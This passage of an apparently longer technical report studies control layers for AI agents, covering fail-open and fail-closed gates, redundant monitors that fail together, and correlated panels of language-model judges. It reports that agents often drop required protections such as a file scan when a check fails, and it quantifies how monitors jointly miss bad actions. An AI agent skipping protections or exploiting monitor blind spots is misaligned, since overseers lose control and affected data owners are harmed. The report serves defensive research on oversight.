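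An agent can also lose part of its policy without any error. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) describes 48 test cases in which the policy text might not fit in the model's prompt. One system called the model regardless, and in 25 cases part of the policy was missing. With a check before each call, the system never silently omitted policy text, but it stopped in 25 cases.

Weng and colleagues' follow-up suggests that fail-open errors are rarely dangerous. They found 146 such gaps, and only one had a missing condition that was part of a route by which a bad reply could do damage. However, they were looking for bad replies caused by attackers or by the model's mistakes, not for outages. They also excluded faults that need a non-default setting, such as turning on an optional checker. When a model provider goes down, every call to it takes the error path, and nobody has counted how many of these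 programs would then approve everything.

### Gates with fixed rules

A gate that applies a written rule doesn't need a language model, so it has fewer ways to fail. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such gates on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. The test's booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. If an agent cancels a ticket the customer isn't entitled to cancel, the tool reports success. In 78% of the observed failures, the final booking data was wrong and no tool had reported an error.

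The researchers wrote four small programs that read the booking and the proposed change before the change takes effect. The programs covered cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent hadn't read. The comparison below counts a run as successful if the final data is right.

| Agent | Runs in each arrangement | Success without gates | Success with gates |
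|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The result for GPT-4o mini is solid because a repeat with new random seeds found almost the same gain. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker because Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat it, and the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points. In both cases, they tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for.

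Fixed rules can also be consistently wrong. In a wider audit, all 161 of the cancellation gate's refusals were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals were wrong. Even a correct refusal doesn't always help. On one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. That difference could be chance, but a bug in one gate blocked corrected requests that the shop's tool would have accepted. This supports the case for fewer controls, at least where a control repeats a check that already works.

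Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open. If one crashes, the system records the error and lets the action through, so that a bug in a gate can't block legitimate work. Recording the error makes this design better than the policy checker that hid its errors. But if all four gates crashed, the agents would run without them, as in the table's "without gates" column, and the airline would find out only if somebody read the log.

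### Refusing the action without stopping the agent

These results are evidence against trusting agents to continue after a check fails. Many agents drop a protection when it fails, clear error messages don't reliably prevent this, and the finished work doesn't show that it happened. AWS's advice that agents finish their work in progress is therefore safe only if something outside the agent still enforces the protections the work needs.

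They are also evidence against stopping agents completely. Ma and colleagues' gate refused individual actions but left the agents running, and the agents often found another way to meet the same condition. If the file scanner had failed and the control layer had halted every agent, DeepSeek Flash would have finished none of the tasks it finished safely with help.

How much work agents can still complete depends on which actions the gate blocks. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but no permissions or approvals for sensitive changes, roughly as if an approval service had gone down and the gate had failed closed. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. It didn't fall at all in the telecoms part of the test, where legitimate tasks needed no changes. For robots, *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes exempting a short list of pre-approved emergency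 actions, such as stopping or calling for help.

So the same design can fit both views while the gate works and only a service behind it has failed. The views conflict again when the gate itself is down. Suppose that one upload in 100 contains something sensitive. If agents skip the scan about half the time, as they did on average with targeted faults, one upload in 200 leaks something. Letting them continue is then worthwhile only if a leak does less than about 200 times as much harm as a stopped upload. For Qwen Plus, which lost its protections in 75% of unguarded runs during faults, that limit falls to about 133 times. Continuing might be worthwhile for a late sales report, but not for a hospital's patient records.

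Ma and colleagues also tested how the gate handles out-of-date permissions, using scripted actions instead of live agents. In 112 cases, permission changed or the authorisation service became unavailable after the agent had planned an action. A version of the gate that relied on permission from the start of the session allowed all 112 actions, while a version that rechecked before each action refused them all. A lease can also allow actions based on out-of-date permission until it expires, which is another reason to make irreversible actions wait.

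### An experiment that would decide between stopping and continuing

Nobody has yet compared stopping with continuing within limits while the gate itself is down. The methods exist. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that runs an agent with and without a fault while keeping every other tool response the same, so that any difference comes from the fault. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, build matched scenarios that differ in one respect, such as whether anyone is overseeing the agent or whether the action is reversible. An experiment could combine the two and assign agents at random to five arrangements:

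| Arrangement | What happens during the outage |
|---|---|
| Control keeps working | Every action still gets a check |
| Stop | The enforcement point refuses every action |
| Continue within limits | Agents use stored rules and a lease, and irreversible actions wait |
| Fail open | Agents act without checks |
| Never had a control | Nothing changes, because there was no check |

Comparing the second and third arrangements would address the dispute between stopping and continuing. The outages should last from a minute to several hours and begin at different points in a job, because stopping does the most harm when the work is half done. Researchers would add up the damage, the cost of repairing half-finished work and the value of what the agents completed. Stopping would look better if agents working under limits found harmful actions that the limits didn't cover, such as issuing a refund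 while payments are on hold. Continuing would look better if those agents kept to reversible work and left less to repair than the stopped agents did.

Comparing the last two arrangements would show whether agents act more recklessly when a control they expect has failed than when they never had one. Measuring the extra freedom that managers give agents because a control exists would require a separate study of companies.

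The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. Detecting a rise in harmful runs from 10% to 15% would take about 700 runs in each arrangement for each model judged separately. Ma and colleagues had 36 runs for each model in each condition. Most of the additional runs should use new tasks rather than repeat the same 12 templates, because an agent tends to handle the same task the same way each time.

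## Whether redundant controls fail together

Spreading control over several parts protects agents only if the parts fail at different times. The quorum bounds and the downtime figures for redundant copies depend on this. Engineers call the failure of several parts from one shared cause a *common-cause failure*. Most evidence on such failures comes from experiments with separately written programs and panels of language models, and from outages at large cloud companies.

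### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose three monitors check each payment, any one of them can block it, and each misses 10% of bad payments. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of bad payments get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as an out-of-date supplier record. These shared misses make up 1% of bad payments, and every one of them gets past all three monitors. The monitors' separate misses add less than 0.1%, so about 1.1% of bad payments get through, eleven times as many as before. Extra monitors can't bring the figure below 1%:

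| Monitors | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 1.0% |

The same arithmetic applies to crashes. If two copies of a policy engine are each down 0.1% of the time, and a tenth of that downtime has a shared cause, both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If their failures were independent, the figure would be 32 seconds. Adding a third copy would reduce the 53 minutes by less than half a minute. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the *beta factor*, and Sagan's argument about jet engines depends on a similar fraction.

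Errors don't always divide neatly into shared and separate ones, so researchers often measure correlation instead. For each judge, they write down a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, then compare the lists. The correlation is 1 if two judges are wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 if one judge's errors are unrelated to the other's. If n judges have an average correlation of r, the *effective number of votes* is:

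n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n. A correlation of r between votes multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1) × r, so the panel is only as precise as a smaller number of independent judges. As n grows, that number approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.4, a panel of any size is worth at most 2.5 independent votes.

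This measure can make a dangerous correlation look harmless. The three monitors that share a tenth of their misses have a correlation of only about 0.09 and count as 2.5 independent votes, yet they let through eleven times as many bad payments as independent monitors would. The effective number describes how precise a panel's average verdict is, so a company has to count directly how often every monitor misses the same bad action.

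### Programs written from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that such versions fail independently.

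Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version, without communicating, for an imaginary missile defence system. The program had to test radar readings against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases. Later work by the same team traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

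*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests and went on to the million cases.

Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. If the other 21 had failed independently at their measured rates, at least two would have failed together on about 115 cases, but this happened on 429. Using different languages didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

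The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so these programs could wrongly conclude that the points didn't fit. Another group of errors came from the specification's ambiguous description of angles.

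Redundancy still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues simulated majority votes for all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups failed 131 times. The share that never failed was 56% for single programs and 68% for groups.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 cases, more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. The worst group of three failed on 419 cases, because a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

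A company's written policy could cause the same trouble as the missile specification. Suppose it requires a manager's approval for payments over $20,000 but doesn't specify whether the amount includes tax. Three teams that each build a policy engine from that sentence may all leave tax out, and all three engines would approve a payment that should have gone to a manager.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

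A test that uses only one specification is narrow. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the failures of the rest.

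If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, they would be expected to share one failed test by chance (6 × 5 / 30). On average, 66% of the program pairs for a problem shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On tests of extreme or unusual inputs, the figure was 72%. Some of this overlap may occur because certain tests are harder for every program.

Average reliability, the share of cases in which a program or group passed every test, rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with the ones that independent failures would have produced. Voting achieved 43% of the possible gain with three programs and 44% with five. The results for groups of three show which kinds of difference mattered:

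| What varied | Share of possible gain, if the same in all three | Share of possible gain, if different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt style | 41% | 44% |

No combination of models did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the strongest pair reached 0.97. A company can choose the best model only if it knows which one that is for the job, which requires tests with known answers. If it doesn't know, using several models protects it from relying on a single bad one.

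Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of relying on overall figures, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. Two monitors that miss different payments in a test may therefore still share a weakness, and a different set of payments could expose it in both at once.

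The twelve models didn't include the largest ones available. Contest problems are also clearer than most real specifications, and Nogueira and colleagues expect that clarity to make independence easier to achieve.

### Panels of language-model judges

Different versions of a program can share the same permanent mistake in their code. Language models that judge each case afresh could in principle make more varied errors, so developers often combine several of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much combining them helps.

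Kohli had nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A majority of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of text, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02% for independent judges.

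Ambiguous sentences explain only part of this. On the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges that chose the better of two responses to a prompt. Their main panel used five open-weight models, each with two styles of judging prompt. Together, these ten judges were worth 3.51 votes. The researchers also tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

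| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| Kohli: best model from each family | 7 | About 0.44 | 1.93 |
| Hossain and colleagues: open-weight models | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six commercial models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 |
| Hossain and colleagues: the six, plus five open-weight judges | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 |

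Using models from different families barely reduced the correlation between them. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that commercial models from different providers were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other.

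This seems to conflict with the programming experiment, where model choice mattered most, but the two studies made different comparisons. Nogueira and colleagues compared repeated attempts by one model with attempts by different models, while Kohli compared different models from one company with models from several. Together, the results suggest that adding a second model helps more than running the same one again, but that choosing one from another company adds little.

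Mixing judges of different ability helped more. The correlation between commercial and open-weight judges was 0.07, so adding five open-weight judges to the six commercial ones doubled the number of effective votes. But the open-weight judges were weaker and made more mistakes. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time on these items, while GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% by themselves. On a second set of items, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

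Some judges on a panel can also fail together even when the average correlation is low. Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key for up to 20% of 2,000 items, choosing items where judges with a strong bias towards a response's position had favoured the response that now counted as wrong. The majority became less reliable, but the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A company that tracked only the number of effective votes would have thought its panel was improving.

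### From judging text to checking actions

These judges labelled text and could not stop an agent. Their exact correlations may not apply to monitors, which often check facts that a company has on record. The judges also made errors often, while the errors that matter most in a monitor are rare. The method is still useful for monitors, and the warning that different brands of model do not give independent opinions still applies.

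A control layer also needn't use majority votes. If any monitor can block a payment, a second one can be worthwhile even when its errors are strongly correlated with the first's. For two monitors that each miss a share p of bad payments, with a correlation of r, the share that both miss is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 10% of bad payments, with Kohli's correlation of 0.391, both will miss 4.5% of bad payments. That is far more than the 1% expected if they failed independently, but less than half of what one monitor misses.

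In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that payment monitors tended to fail together when they read the same evidence, and that separate sources of evidence and a rule-based monitor made the group more reliable.

### Redundant automation at AWS

Redundant parts can also interfere with each other. Such interference started the AWS outage of October 2025, in a system that maintains records for DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. According to AWS, a program called the Planner produces plans that assign traffic to load balancers, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Each copy runs in its own Availability Zone and can do the job alone, so updates continue if one copy or zone fails.

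On the night of 19 October, one Enactor became unusually slow while applying an old plan. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but it didn't check again. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting obsolete ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every address from the record. None of the three Enactors could apply another plan after that, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

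Running a single Enactor would have prevented the collision, but a crash would then have stopped updates. AWS turned the automation off worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans. It didn't respond by removing the extra Enactors.

Copies of a payment gateway could collide in the same way if they updated a shared list of permissions. A slow copy might write back an old list and restore an agent's access just after a manager had revoked it. To prevent this, the storage system should check each update as it is written and reject any that is older than the current version.

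Automatic failover caused more trouble later that morning. Health checks on load balancers began to fail because some new servers didn't yet have their network settings. The failover system then took capacity out of service, including load balancers that were working properly. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off automatic failover. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

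AWS's customer support site also had a backup, and it moved to another region as designed. The site could bypass a system holding account data if that system returned an error. But the system returned invalid answers instead, so the bypass did not activate and the site blocked legitimate customers.

### Failover at Microsoft

A shared defect and a failover combined to disrupt Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, on 12 and 13 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that made the service's gateway servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect was exposed when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, a failover had moved traffic from Microsoft's Teams service to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the gateways could normally have handled all three conditions together.

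The defective change had begun to reach servers in July, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. Load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores. The extra servers protected Microsoft against separate hardware failures but not against a defect that the affected servers shared.

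The Teams traffic arrived through an automatic failover about 15 hours before the outage. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that Microsoft considered the failover routine. When gateway servers began to fail, Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which also failed. More than 80% stopped responding in less than two hours. Safeguards between parts of the network should have contained the failure, but a separate fault disabled them.

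Redirected load can spread a failure. Suppose ten monitors each handle 80 checks a second and can manage at most 100. If one fails, the other nine handle about 89 each. If two fail, the remaining eight are at their limit. A third failure gives the other seven about 114 each, and they all fail. If those seven instead rejected the excess, they would still complete 700 of the 800 checks each second, and a fail-closed gateway would hold back the other 100 actions.

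Recovery was slow for a similar reason. Servers that came back received so much waiting traffic that they stopped responding again. Engineers had to restart each server, install the repair, restart it again and gradually return it to service. Most of the disruption lasted almost 24 hours.

Microsoft plans to divide the gateways into smaller sections and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*. Like Cloudflare's cells, these sections would keep a fault from spreading, but each would need its own spare capacity because it could no longer use that of all the others.

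One of these systems maintained internet addresses and the other carried email and related traffic, so neither was a control layer for AI agents. The outages show that redundancy can start or spread a failure, but not that it usually does. Neither company said in its account how often a spare Enactor or a traffic failover has prevented an outage.

### Which differences help, and what they cost

Extra copies of a control reduce common-cause failures only if they differ in whatever causes the failure. For payment monitors, the most useful difference is probably the evidence they read. One could read the invoice, another the company's record of the supplier, and a third the warehouse's record of what arrived. A wrong invoice would then affect only the first monitor.

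Separate evidence takes work to maintain because somebody has to keep the supplier record up to date, and a new supplier may not have one. The evidence may also be less separate than it looks. If a clerk copied the bank details from the invoice into the supplier record, two monitors are both relying on the invoice.

The records must also be available when the monitors need them. If a payment requires all three records, and each is available 99.9% of the time, at least one will be unavailable for about 26 hours a year. Requiring any two would almost eliminate that downtime if the records fail independently, but it would also let a payment through when the third monitor has a good reason to object.

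A rule-based check fails for different reasons from a language model. It applies a payment limit the same way every time, and it can run when a model provider is down. It costs very little to run, and the expense is in writing the rules, testing them and updating them when the policy changes. Rules also miss harmful actions that nobody anticipated, so they can't replace a model that looks for suspicious behaviour. If the rules and the model's instructions come from the same ambiguous policy, they can still share an error.

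Separate operators protect against a bad release or an administrator's mistake. If two companies each run a payment check and release their own updates, a file that crashes one check won't automatically reach the other. But the customer has to pay both companies, give both access to its data, and maintain its rules and permissions twice.

Two operators may also depend on the same supplier without knowing it. During the AWS outage, customers of the Redshift data warehouse in every region temporarily could not run queries with one kind of login. Because of a defect, Redshift looked up those users' groups through a service in Northern Virginia. A backup in another region would have failed with the original. A company could look for such dependencies in advance by cutting off one region or supplier in a test and seeing what else stops.

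When any one monitor can block a payment, monitors that make different mistakes also block more legitimate payments. Suppose each of three monitors wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate payments. Together they block 1% if they always make the same mistakes, but almost 3% if their mistakes are independent. For a company that pays 1,000 invoices a month, independent mistakes would mean about 30 wrongly blocked payments instead of 10. The company would need people to review them, or a rule that lets a payment proceed when only one monitor flags it.

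### How to measure joint failures

A company can't use its ordinary logs to learn how often its monitors fail together, because a bad payment that every monitor approves looks the same in the log as a good one.

The obvious way to estimate how many cases two monitors both miss gives too low a number when their errors are positively correlated. Suppose agents propose 1,000 bad payments and each monitor catches 900. With a correlation of 0.391, both monitors catch the same 845, so together they catch 955 and miss 45. An analyst who sees only the caught payments and assumes independence will estimate the total at 900 × 900 / 845, or about 959, and conclude that only about four got past both monitors.

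The company therefore needs test actions whose correct answers it already knows. It could submit 1,000 bad payments in a sealed copy of its systems and record each monitor's verdict separately. If three monitors each missed 10% independently, about one payment would get past all three. If a tenth of each monitor's misses were common to all three, about eleven would. Researchers could then change one thing at a time, such as the model, its supplier, the evidence or the use of fixed rules, and see which change most reduced the number of payments that all three miss. They should measure wrongful refusals in the same way, using legitimate payments.

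The test payments need to resemble the ones agents will propose. In the judge experiments, correlations differed between sets of text, so a result for invoices may not hold for database changes. The researchers should also report which monitors failed together, because an average can hide a group that tends to fail together.

The beta factor is the share of redundant parts' failures in which other parts fail from the same cause. To estimate it for crashes, operators would have to record every such failure of a redundant part, including those that a spare covered without anyone noticing. If 10 of 100 recorded failures had a shared cause, the true share would probably be between about 5% and 18%. One company might need years to record 100 failures, so several would have to pool their records.

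Operators could also test failover before they need it. Microsoft's load tests missed the defect because the traffic and machines differed from those in production. A realistic test of a control layer would involve switching off one more part on production hardware at the busiest hour, with some capacity already out of service.
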